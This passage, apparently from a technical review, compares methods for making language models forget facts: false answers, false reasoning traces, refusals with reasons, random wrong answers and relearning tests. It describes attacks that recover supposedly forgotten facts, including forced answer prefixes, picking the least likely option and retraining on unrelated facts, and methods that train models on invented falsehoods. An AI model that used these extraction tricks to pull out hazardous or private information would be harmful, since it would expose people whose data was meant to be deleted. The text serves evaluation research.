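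The proposed remedy is to push down the model's own likely answers too, which the paper calls its beliefs. One version works on single tokens. At each position $i$ in the true answer, it replaces the usual target with a mixture:

$$t_i=(1-\lambda)\,e_i+\lambda\,q_i,\qquad L=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_i t_i\cdot\log\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $e_i$ puts all its weight on the true token, and $q_i$ spreads its weight over the tokens that are currently most likely under the model. Minimizing $L$ lowers the probability of all these tokens. The second version samples whole answers, such as "She mainly writes in English", and adds them to the forget set.

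Sampling whole answers worked better. On TOFU's largest forget set, the method scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for a retrained model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only slightly higher than NPO, 0.64 to 0.63. It also cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. General knowledge scores fell from 58% to 54%, while NPO lowered them to 44%.

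These rankings depend heavily on the set-up. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, collected nine unlearning methods, including AltPO, in one codebase. They compared eight methods and ranked SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, first, though they warned about the limits of their ranking procedure. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* used the same codebase, but its SimNPO score on the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.47, well behind NPO.

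AltPO and belief suppression both train the model on text it wrote. AltPO prompts the model for false answers and makes them more likely. Belief suppression uses the original question as the prompt, which mostly produces rewordings of the truth, and then makes those less likely. AltPO wasn't in the comparison, so we don't know how often its models reword the true answer. It passes the forget quality test, but that is only partly reassuring because NPO passes too.

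### Partial Model Collapse

Both of these methods use the true answer in training. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that an unlearning method should avoid training on the information it is meant to remove. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, exploits a known problem with training models on their own output. Over many rounds, rarer outputs disappear until the model produces only a few.

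The method asks the current model a forget question several times, picks the reply least like the model's original answer, and fine-tunes on it. The updated model then answers again. Ordinary training on the retain set continues alongside. The score for a reply $y_i$ is

$$r(y_i)=1-\text{ROUGE-L}(y_i,y_0)$$

where $y_0$ is the answer that the model gave before unlearning.

Scholten and colleagues illustrate this with the name of Harry Potter's owl, Hedwig. The original answer is "Answer is Hedwig", and the model now offers "Easy: Hedwig", "Answer is John" and "No idea". The model trains on "No idea", which scores 1 because it shares no words with the original. But word overlap is misleading here too, since "Easy: Hedwig" scores 0.67 despite containing the name, while "Answer is John" scores only 0.33. This is harmless if training continues until the replies share no words with the original,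 but if it stops earlier, the model may still give the name.

The selection can work quickly. If 5% of the model's replies share no words with the original answer, ten samples have about a 40% chance of including at least one such reply. If the model learned to match the selected replies perfectly, about 40% of its replies would be of this kind after one round and over 99% after two. But if it never gave such a reply, there would be nothing to select. Scholten and colleagues prove that repeated selection drives the expected score to its maximum, provided the model starts with some chance of producing a top-scoring reply. Llama 3.2 3B reached the maximum within 50 training steps. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, needed at least ten samples per question, and with ten it didn't collapse until the eighth pass.

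The claim that the method works without the true answer holds only in the sense that nobody has to supply that answer and the method doesn't use it as a fixed training target. The score still compares each reply with the model's original answer, $y_0$. Before unlearning, the three models in the experiments reproduced 92% to 99% of the wording of the true answers, so for a well-memorized fact, $y_0$ is effectively the true answer. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the early samples can also contain the true answer.

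They tested 100 settings for each method on TOFU's largest forget set and found that Partial Model Collapse gave a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.592 after unlearning, compared with 0.604 for the original model. Phi-1.5's score on easy science questions fell further, from 0.762 to 0.689, though some of that loss may come from the initial fine-tuning on TOFU.

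Scholten and colleagues also drew 100 replies to each forget question and kept the one closest to the correct answer. Refusal training seemed effective until they forced replies to begin with "The answer is:", after which the models gave much of the information they had supposedly forgotten. Models trained with Partial Model Collapse leaked far less under both attacks.

Two further tests showed side effects of training directly against the true answer. In ordinary Wikipedia text, NPO lowered the probability of words that also appeared in the forget set by 0.12 on average. It also sometimes made the true answer so improbable that an attacker could find it by picking the least likely option in a multiple-choice question. Partial Model Collapse showed neither effect. AltPO also trains against the true answer, so it might share both problems, but the tests did not include it.

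The model's replies after unlearning are less impressive. They settled into invented facts, gibberish or statements that the information was unavailable, and Scholten and colleagues report that Llama typically gave no reply at all. An empty reply gets the maximum score because it shares no words with the original. Partial Model Collapse therefore uses anti-samples only some of the time. "Answer is John" is an anti-sample, but "No idea" and silence are not. AltPO is better suited to keeping the model's answers fluent.

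### False answers without rationales

AltPO's results show that unlearning doesn't require misleading rationales, at least as TOFU measures it. For the largest forget set, AltPO made two training passes over 2,000 false answers, five for each of 400 questions, none with a supporting argument.

This doesn't show whether rationales would have made training faster. The alternatives may have some of the same effect as a rationale, since five sentences about Hsiao's parents give the model more false text to learn from than one. CiPO later combined repeated rounds of preference optimization with written reasoning.

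A false answer can do harm even without a rationale. Mekala and colleagues worry that a model trained on a single alternative will repeat it confidently and so spread misinformation. This hardly matters for Hsiao Yun-Hwa, who is fictional, but a real person who asks a company to delete their data might not want the model to make up details about their family.

Their self-confidence score, based on the probability that a model assigns to its own replies, fell from 0.87 with one alternative to 0.78 with five. They suggest that a separate filter could then withhold the least certain answers, but they didn't test one. The retain model scored 0.89 on the same questions although it was never trained on these authors, so a model can have a high confidence score even when its answers are entirely made up. Ye and colleagues later measured how often AltPO leads to made-up answers and how much it reduces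 performance on the retain set.

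## CiPO and false chains of thought in reasoning models

UnSTAR and AltPO were tested on models that answer directly. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The trace can reveal a fact the model was meant to forget even when the answer doesn't. *CiPO*, by Junyi Li, Yongqiang Chen and Ningning Ding, extends counterfactual tuning to the trace by training the model on a false answer together with false reasoning that leads to it.

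### Why the trace can still contain the fact

For a question $x$, a reasoning model produces a trace $c$ and then an answer $a$, with probability

$$\pi_\theta(c,a\mid x)=\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c)$$

Unlearning that trains only on the answer acts on the second factor. The model can then write in its chain of thought that Harry received his letter from Hogwarts and must have studied there, but still answer "I don't know".

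In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) trained a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about some invented authors, but left the reasoning trace out of the loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, forgetting scored 0.918 in the answers and 0.082 in the traces.

A model can also reveal the fact when the trace is missing. Yoon and colleagues forced unlearned models to skip their reasoning or replace it with a short remark that the question needed little thought. One model had learned to write "I don't know" in both the trace and the answer. After four passes through the training data, it seemed to have forgotten everything, but it still gave answers close to the true ones when its reasoning was suppressed. Perhaps it had learned to refuse after a certain kind of trace, while the direct link from question to answer remained.

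*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tests whether a leaking trace and a clean answer prove that the weights still hold the fact. Li, Fan and Zhuang taught a model a distinctive phrase about each of 60 invented authors, then applied NPO to the answers alone. Given the first few tokens of each phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its answers and 83% of its traces. When they replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence, the rate in answers fell to 37%. In a second run with a different random seed, the same replacement raised it to 100%. The weights were the same before and after each replacement, so the gap between the trace and answer rates depends partly on what text comes before the answer. A leaking trace still discloses the fact, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much the model has retained.

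### How R-TOFU scores an answer and a trace

Yoon and colleagues built the R-TOFU benchmark by adding reasoning traces to TOFU's 4,000 questions. The questions are about fictional authors, so the researchers had no existing reasoning to imitate. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question to ask about a real author, and collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the rewritten version. GPT-4o then wrote a trace for the original question in the same style. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the questions, traces and answers.

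The answer score combines word overlap with the true answer ($R$), similarity to the model's answer before unlearning as measured by sentence embeddings ($C$), and how often a classifier judges that the new answer implies the true one ($S$):

$$A=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1-R}+\frac{1}{1-C}+\frac{1}{1-S}}$$

The trace score has the same form. Its parts are word overlap, embedding similarity and a GPT-4o rating of how much of the fact the trace gives away. Because a model may reorder its reasoning, Yoon and colleagues match each sentence $s_j^*$ of the original trace with the most similar sentence $s_i$ of the new one, and average over the $M$ original sentences:

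$$\mathrm{sim}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\,\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_j^*)$$

These similarity measures favor text that differs, whether or not the fact is gone. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) compared a model whose traces had broken down into strings of punctuation with one that restated the question and politely declined to answer. Neither revealed the facts, but the punctuation had higher dissimilarity scores on 96% of prompts.

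The same flaw affects false answers. One R-TOFU question asks for the full name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The true answer repeats these details in a full sentence and ends with the name Wei-Jun Chen. CiPO's false answer changes only the name, to Shun-Lin Kao. This replaces the one fact that matters but leaves 15 of the sentence's 18 words unchanged (counting "Wei" and "Jun" separately), so $1-R$ is only 0.17. If every false answer were like this, the answer score could not exceed 0.375, even with perfect marks on the other two parts.

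### Writing the false reasoning

CiPO generates anti-samples with the same model that will undergo unlearning. In the first prompt, the model receives the question and the true answer, with instructions to write a plausible false answer that changes all the relevant facts and is no longer than the original. For example, Kalkidan Abera's "International Health Literature Award" becomes the "African Union Prize for Literature".

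A second prompt presents the false answer as true and asks for confident reasoning that leads to it. This is rationalization as in STaR, except that the hint is false. For the Taipei question, the model wrote a trace of nearly 200 words. The trace opens with the fact that Taipei is the capital of Taiwan, then introduces Shun-Lin Kao as someone who "comes to mind". It includes a step that checks and confirms his date of birth, then describes him as a writer on leadership and names two of his books.

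This trace contains no evidence for the false answer. The model imitates a person trying to remember someone, including the doubt and the check that resolves it. That may be the right kind of rationale for a question about a name, since nobody could deduce the name Wei-Jun Chen from his birthday either. The trace is also more elaborate than UnSTAR's explanations.

The prompt also tells the model not to mention any information about the answer in its reasoning, but the name Shun-Lin Kao appears four times in the printed trace. Li, Chen and Ding don't describe a filter for traces that break an instruction or include the true answer.

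CiPO uses the target model rather than a stronger outside one to write the false chains of thought, because the target model's text is already in its own style and vocabulary. Training then has to change less about how the model writes. The paper describes the result as what the model would say if it had never encountered the forgotten fact. That seems too generous, because such a model would have no particular reason to remember Shun-Lin Kao.

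CiPO puts the reasoning before the answer, as STaR did. The imitation loss for a false trace $c^*$ and false answer $a^*$ therefore splits into

$$-\log\pi_\theta(c^*\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c^*)$$

The name is already in the trace by the time the model reaches the answer, so the second term is probably small and most of the training acts on the trace. This fits how reasoning models work, but it may leave the direct link from the question to Wei-Jun Chen largely intact. Suppressing the reasoning, as Yoon and colleagues did, would be a good way to test this, but Li, Chen and Ding don't report doing so.

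### The loss and the changing dispreferred answer

Training begins with a warm-up, during which the model imitates the false traces and answers and also trains on the retain set. After the warm-up, each pass through the data starts by putting the forget questions to the current model. Its replies become the dispreferred side of a preference pair, and the false trace and answer remain the preferred side throughout. The loss for pass $t$ is

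$$L_t=\mathbb{1}(t>T)\,L_{SimPO}+\alpha L_{NLL}+\omega L_r$$

Here $T$ is the length of the warm-up, so the first term is zero until the warm-up ends. The imitation loss $L_{NLL}$ applies throughout, and $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set. In the experiments, $\alpha$ and $\omega$ are both 1.

The preference term is SimPO, a variant of DPO. If $y_c$ is the false trace and answer together, and $y_{t-1}$ is the model's own latest output, then

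$$L_{SimPO}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

$$m=\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_{t-1}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{t-1}\mid x)-\gamma$$

The vertical bars denote length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because traces can be long and of unequal length, and a longer text would otherwise look less probable just because it has more tokens. The constant $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the false text must score above the model's own output. Unlike DPO, SimPO doesn't compare either text with its probability before unlearning. Li, Chen and Ding consider this an advantage because the earlier model still holds the fact they want removed.

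Each preference update is weighted by $1/(1+e^m)$. Take $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ for illustration. If the average log-probability per token is $-1.0$ for the false text and $-0.3$ for the model's own output, $m$ is $-2.4$ and the weight is 0.92. Once training has changed these to $-0.3$ and $-1.5$, $m$ is 1.4 and the weight drops to 0.20. The updates get smaller as the model learns to prefer the false text, much as they do in NPO.

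Li, Chen and Ding refresh the dispreferred outputs because the model keeps changing. Suppose the original trace says that Wei-Jun Chen comes to mind. Training against that sentence makes it unlikely, but the model may start reaching the same name through his books on sustainability. A fresh sample contains this new reasoning, which a fixed set of outputs would miss, so the next pass trains against it. Resampling also addresses the rewording problem that NPO had with Hsiao Yun-Hwa's choice of language.

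Refreshing the pairs becomes less useful as unlearning succeeds. If the model reproduces the false text exactly, the two sides of the pair are identical and the preference term gives no gradient. If it invents a third author instead, the loss makes that author less likely too, although the reply leaked nothing. The procedure treats each sampled reply as the one to avoid without checking whether it contains the true fact.

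### Results on invented authors

The model that Yoon and colleagues released for their benchmark was badly damaged. It scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and 0.24 on MMLU, about the same as guessing. Li, Chen and Ding therefore fine-tuned their own starting model, which scored 0.62 on GSM8K and 0.52 on MMLU.

Their comparison includes two methods aimed at reasoning models. ReasonedIDK, by Yoon and colleagues, trains on reasoning that ends in a refusal. R²MU, which *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) introduced, pushes the model's internal activity during the forgotten reasoning towards random values. With 10% of the authors to forget, the results were:

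| Method | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in traces | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 | not reported |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0 |
| "I don't know" in the answer only | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
| ReasonedIDK | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| R²MU | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CiPO | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

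CiPO kept most of the model's usefulness and nearly all its arithmetic ability, with GSM8K scores between 0.56 and 0.61 across the three forget-set sizes. Its forgetting scores were moderate, and R²MU did better on traces. When forgetting 1% of the authors, CiPO scored 0.55 on both answers and traces, with utility at 0.67. At 5%, it scored 0.52 on answers and 0.61 on traces.

False answers in the old wording lower the answer score, so a score of 0.55 doesn't mean that 45% of the facts remain. The score can't confirm that the facts are gone, either. Gradient ascent gets a perfect trace score, but the resulting model has no utility left.

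NPO and the refusal methods train in quite different ways, but they all scored 0 on the GSM8K arithmetic test and close to 0.23 on MMLU, as did the damaged model that Yoon and colleagues released. Something in a shared training set-up, rather than the methods themselves, may have caused this. R²MU, which Li, Chen and Ding ran from separate code, avoided most of the damage. It is therefore the fairest comparison for CiPO in the table, and CiPO's lead over it is modest.

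### Results on real people

GPT-4o wrote R-TOFU's traces, and the model learned the authors in a single round of fine-tuning. For a more realistic test, Li, Chen and Ding looked for facts about real people that the model had learned in ordinary training. They started from a dataset with 20 questions about each person and kept 260 questions that the model answered correctly in two separate rounds, such as when Daniel Defoe was born. They randomly assigned half of these questions to the forget set and the rest to the retain set.

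A language model judged whether each answer was correct, which avoids the problem with similar wording. Using another prompt, it also rated how much of the fact each trace revealed, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Correct on forget set | Trace leak score | Correct on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.0% | 0.79 | 79.1% |
| "I don't know" in the answer only | 5.4% | 0.64 | 10.4% |
| ReasonedIDK | 55.0% | 0.53 | 49.6% |
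| R²MU | 34.9% | 0.45 | 70.4% |
| CiPO | 31.8% | 0.44 | 81.5% |

CiPO has the best combination of forgetting and retention here. R²MU forgot almost as much, but its retain accuracy fell by 0.19, while CiPO's rose slightly. That rise was about three questions out of 130, which could be chance. The retain loss trained the model on the retain set, so retain accuracy here doesn't measure what happened to facts outside the training data.

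The measurements don't support the abstract's description of CiPO as "completely removing knowledge from both the intermediate CoT steps and the final answer" (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace). After unlearning, the model still answered almost a third of the forget questions correctly, and its traces still leaked more than half as much as before. These questions were not designed to trick the model. Near the end of the paper, Li, Chen and Ding more cautiously warn that leaks may persist under adversarial prompting.

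A second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gave similar results. Correct answers on the forget set fell from 82.2% to 34.1%, and the trace leak score fell from 0.87 to 0.48. Retain accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.1%, a retain cost of about 0.08. This makes it less likely that CiPO's partial forgetting and good retention on the first model were a fluke.

### Imitation alone did very little

Li, Chen and Ding also removed CiPO's components one at a time, using R-TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions. After only the warm-up, in which the model imitated the false traces and answers, it kept its utility but forgot almost nothing. Removing the preference term reduced forgetting more than any other change. Using fixed dispreferred samples instead of fresh ones also reduced it considerably.

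Without the warm-up, however, both utility and forgetting in the answers fell substantially. Li, Chen and Ding explain that the false texts resemble the originals so closely that preference training cannot easily separate them at first. Imitation prepares the model for the preference step, and continuing it through the later passes helps keep the outputs stable.

This agrees with AltPO's ablation, where imitation also did little until training penalized the true answer too. The two experiments used different models and different measures of forgetting, and only one included reasoning. Together they give good reason to doubt methods that only imitate anti-samples, such as UnSTAR. A model can learn to produce "Shun-Lin Kao" without losing much of its tendency to produce "Wei-Jun Chen". A developer who already has the anti-samples could pair each one with the model's own current answer with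 little extra work.

The length of the warm-up limits the evidence. Li, Chen and Ding report five passes through the data in total, with a warm-up of three or five. Under their pseudocode, a warm-up of five would leave no passes for the preference step, so either the total excludes the warm-up or the runs that used preferences had only two preference passes. The starting model had trained on the true facts for 15 passes, so three passes of imitation may have been too few to overwrite them. UnSTAR, by contrast, keeps training on a question until the answer changes. The run without the preference term is a better comparison if it lasted as long as the full method, since it then amounts to a longer warm-up.

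The scoring may also have hidden some forgetting. A model that had learned the false answer about Taipei perfectly would still get a low answer score because its answer reused the wording of the original sentence. Preference training pushes the model away from its current wording as well as its facts, so it could raise the score partly by making the sentences less alike. Li, Chen and Ding tested only the full method on the real people, where a judge checked the facts.

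Imitation can change a reasoning model when the new text is different enough. ReasonedIDK's loss is pure imitation, although it is classified as preference optimization. In the same experiments, on the same 40 questions, it scored 0.74 for forgetting in answers and 0.57 in traces, both higher than CiPO, but its utility was much lower, at 0.49. The ablation is therefore evidence against a few passes of imitating *plausible falsehoods*, and weaker evidence against imitation in general. Repeating it with a judge of factual accuracy and with imitation runs of several lengths would show how much of the effect is real.

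None of the ablations trained on the false answer without the false trace, so they can't show whether the trace speeds up unlearning. But since a reasoning model writes a trace anyway, the false one is also useful because it gives the model something to write in place of the fact.

### Reasoning that ends in a refusal

Reasoning can also lead to a refusal. For ReasonedIDK, Yoon and colleagues replaced each original trace with one in which the model considers the question, becomes hesitant or confused, and concludes that it doesn't know. The loss combines a term for imitating these traces with the ordinary training loss on the retain set. This method resembles CiPO's warm-up, except that the traces express uncertainty instead of a false memory.

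On the smallest forget set, ReasonedIDK scored 0.68 for forgetting in answers and 0.53 in traces, a better balance than replacing only the answer. It also beat a plain "I don't know", which scored 0.34 and 0.41. Its advantage shrank as the forget set grew, and with 10% of the authors to forget, it scored only 0.39 and 0.18.

Maccoby and Wang tested it again with a judge that looked for the facts themselves. The true fact appeared in 33% of answers for the smallest forget set, 68% for the middle one and 84% for the largest. Many of the answers that revealed nothing weren't refusals either, so training on a hesitant trace evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will hesitate. On the middle set, 39% of these answers contained invented facts and 48% were incoherent.

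Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *GUARD*. They scored how closely the reasoning trace and the answer each resembled a refusal, and found little connection between the two scores. A model might reason towards the fact and then abruptly decline to answer. To address this, they take outputs in which the target model leaks the fact and have a stronger model rewrite them so that the reasoning turns to uncertainty before it reaches the fact. They then find guidance vectors that make the frozen model produce such text, and train the model to produce it without the vectors.

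Yan and colleagues also object to invented substitutes and give them lower scores for response quality. CiPO would score lower for the Shun-Lin Kao answer even if no trace of Wei-Jun Chen remained. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the unlearning. A company removing a private address may not want its model to invent one that sends people to a stranger's house, although a refusal can reveal that something was deleted.

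Refusal with reasons can also work on models that don't normally write a trace. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, had a DeepSeek reasoning model explain why each request fell within a forbidden subject, decline it, and suggest a harmless alternative. They trained ordinary models to imitate the explanation and the refusal, and added gradient ascent on the original text together with training on the retain set:

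$$L=L_{target}+\alpha L_{GA}$$

The first term teaches the new response. The second is included because learning a new response may not remove the old knowledge. When the first term was removed, unlearning and retention scores both fell to nearly zero.

On questions about hazardous biology, the method scored 7.0 out of 10 for unlearning, while none of the rival methods reached 3. This score heavily favours the method because it rewards relevant, clear and helpful refusals, which most of the rival methods don't teach models to write. The average retention score hardly changed, at 4.2, because readability rose from 5.5 to 7.1 while specificity fell from 3.5 to 2.6 and logic from 3.6 to 2.9.

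Unlike Li, Chen and Ding, Liao and colleagues tested the effect of removing the reasoning before each refusal while keeping the refusal itself. The unlearning score rose from 7.0 to 9.0, but retention fell from 4.2 to 2.9. In a similar test on TOFU, unlearning also rose from 7.0 to 9.0, and retention fell from 4.9 to 2.4. Without the explanations, the model had learned to refuse more readily, including when it should have answered.

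Here the rationale made unlearning more selective but lowered the unlearning score somewhat. The explanations gave the real reason a request was off limits, so they could help the model tell forbidden subjects from permitted ones. A made-up memory of Shun-Lin Kao contains no information about where the forgetting should stop.

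## Random wrong answers and the relearning test

The tests of UnSTAR, AltPO and CiPO don't show whether the facts are still in the model's weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, and one of the methods they tested uses false answers.

### Every wrong option at once

The random incorrect answer (RIA) method takes its false answers from multiple-choice questions. One question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1971, 1973, 1975 (the right answer) and 1978. RIA turns each wrong option into a plain statement, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1978". It trains the model on all three statements rather than choosing one, and gives no rationale for them. At the same time, it trains the model in the ordinary way on a retain set.

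For a question $x$ with right answer $y$, the forget loss is

$$L_{RIA}=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{w\neq y}\log\pi_\theta(w\mid x)$$

where $w$ runs over the three wrong options. The loss is lowest when the model gives each wrong year a probability of one third and 1975 a probability of zero. A perfectly trained model would therefore never pick the right answer, while a model that knew nothing would pick it a quarter of the time. Anyone who noticed this could find the right year by looking for the one the model avoids. Scholten and colleagues found the same kind of leak in NPO.

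RIA also fits badly with Deeb and Roger's own definition of removal. Suppose Juan Carlos had become king in 1978 instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ for the right answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Under RIA, the right answer determines which three statements go into the training data, so the training itself can leave a trace of it. Training on all four options would avoid this, at the price of training on the fact to be forgotten.

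### Unlearn all the facts, retrain on some, test the rest

Lynch and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model on sentences from the books, which could have taught it the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the forget set into two parts, T and V. They unlearn both, retrain the model on T, and test it on V.

The facts in T and V have to be unrelated, so that learning T doesn't help the model guess V. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help date a Spanish coronation. If the model again dates the coronation to 1975 after retraining on Pac-Man and several hundred other events, the date was probably in the weights all along, and the retraining undid a general tendency to avoid correct dates.

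The measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}$$

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise its score too. Suppose V has 100 four-option questions. The unlearned model answers 30 correctly before retraining and 63 after, and the original model answers 70 correctly after the same retraining. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90%.

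However, a model that knew none of the answers would still get about 25 right by guessing, so the natural floor for the recovery rate is 36%, not zero. Subtracting those 25 from both scores gives (63 − 25)/(70 − 25), so the model recovered about 84% of its accuracy above guessing.

In the experiments, T had 628 questions and V had 157. Deeb and Roger unlearned with plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because they wanted to remove the facts, not one wording of them. They tried six learning rates with up to six passes through T and kept the best result, as an attacker would. They repeated this with a second choice of V, and the remaining uncertainty was at most about 5.5 percentage points.

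### The facts and the limit on damage

The Years dataset asks for the dates of twentieth-century events. For another dataset, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, into ten categories with little in common. They used four for retraining, one for testing and five as the retain set. For WMDP-Deduped, which covers hazardous biology and cybersecurity, they cut 3,260 questions to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, so the model has to learn them by fine-tuning before unlearning.

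A method could do well on all of these by ruining the model, so the main comparison includes only runs that lost at most 5% of the original retain accuracy. For example, a model that started at 60% on the retain set had to stay at 57% or above.

### The facts came back

Deeb and Roger compared RIA with two suppression methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference adds the usual retain loss to gradient ascent. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activity on text it should forget and preserves that activity on other text. Both methods lowered accuracy more than RIA did. On the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, retraining on T then brought accuracy close to its original level for every method, with recovery rates of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this recovery. Accuracy on Years was still high after retraining,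 even when RMU had cut retain accuracy to 25%.

Those results are from 2024. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the same datasets with the instruction-tuned version of the model. The arrows below show the change from accuracy after unlearning to accuracy after retraining, in percent.

| Facts | Before unlearning | Random wrong answers | Gradient difference | RMU |
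|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 63.2 | 18.3 → 65.8 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 24.2 → 68.3 |
| MMLU | 54.7 | 26.7 → 48.4 | 35.0 → 57.6 | 24.8 → 49.0 |
| WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | 26.2 → 52.2 | 30.5 → 62.4 | 29.9 → 64.9 |
| Random Birthdays | 99.3 | 61.7 → 73.8 | 64.9 → 80.2 | 36.3 → 88.5 |

After retraining, accuracy on Years was higher than before unlearning for all three methods, so a fair comparison requires giving the original model the same retraining. Before retraining, RIA had lowered accuracy to 18.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. That could be chance in a test of this size, but we would also expect it from a model that has learned to avoid the right option.

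Guo and colleagues measure recovery by subtraction, which would give RIA 47.5 points on Years. This measure makes methods that barely work look better than they are. For example, NPO's recovery on Random Birthdays was only 7 points because it had left 71.3% of the answers intact before relearning.

RIA resisted retraining best of the three on the hazardous questions, where retraining brought the model back to only 52.2%. But RIA left the model with a score of 1.2 on a general reasoning test, compared with 40.2 after gradient difference, and did similar damage on Years and MMLU. Scores for general factual knowledge stayed around 56, so the model may have lost more of its ability to write out its working than of its knowledge. RIA trains on short, flat statements, while the reasoning test requires worked steps and an exact answer.

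RIA was also the fastest of the six methods that Guo and colleagues timed on Years, taking 8 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for gradient difference. Training on false answers without rationales can therefore be done quickly, but on this dataset relearning undid the change just as quickly.

### What a high recovery rate proves

A high rate is good evidence that the weights still held the facts, provided that T gives no help with V. It doesn't mean that an ordinary user could get the facts out. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. They argue for the stricter standard on the grounds that developers can't try every attack and so tend to overestimate the difficulty.

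A low rate is harder to interpret. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts survived. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The retain set was other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide dates person by person. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore detect facts that were hidden individually, at least in this artificial case.

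Retraining may teach the model something useful about V after all. If a model that never knew the facts rises from 25% to 40% after training on T, then an unlearned model's score of 40% is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays, using a Llama 3 that had never seen them. Its best score was 31.2%, which is close enough to guessing, since the best of several runs tends to be a little lucky.

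Other datasets do much worse on this check. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Phi-1.5, a model released before the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset were invented. Fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors significantly raised its accuracy on other such questions, although it had no earlier knowledge of them to recover. Perhaps the right options shared something that the wrong ones lacked, such as their length or style. A relearning test on these questions would exaggerate how much an unlearned model had kept.

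The same control is hard to run for Years because it requires a model of similar ability that has never read about the twentieth century. The case for hidden knowledge there depends on the dates being unrelated to each other. That seems a safe assumption for exact years, and a jump from 18% to 66% would be hard to explain by test-taking tricks.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

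On Random Birthdays, however, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates below 35% after RIA and gradient difference. The original model answered nearly all the birthday questions correctly, so this corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 35% or less, near the 31.2% of the model that never learned the birthdays. The false answers may therefore have removed the facts. RMU's recovery rate stayed high.

Deeb and Roger had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the forgotten dates came back after retraining. That version's dataset gave some names more than one birthday. A reviewer's question led them to find the duplicates, and the result changed when they removed the duplicates. Guo and colleagues' higher figures for the birthdays are inconclusive, because their RIA model still answered 61.7% correctly before any retraining.

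Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so later training can easily reverse it. They tested only one dataset of facts learned in fine-tuning, but if they are right, this affects much of the evidence for anti-samples. AltPO's main results and many of CiPO's come from TOFU, whose fictional authors the models also learned about in fine-tuning. CiPO made models forget real people only partially, which suggests that these methods might do worse on facts from pretraining.

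### AltPO after relearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran a relearning test on AltPO. They had the model unlearn a forget set of research abstracts and computer code over a series of requests, then retrained it on that set. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned → relearned | Retain set, unlearned → relearned |
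|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 41.7 → 77.6 | 56.2 → 63.5 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 19.8 → 75.9 | 43.1 → 62.1 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 4.8 → 52.4 | 11.6 → 58.7 |

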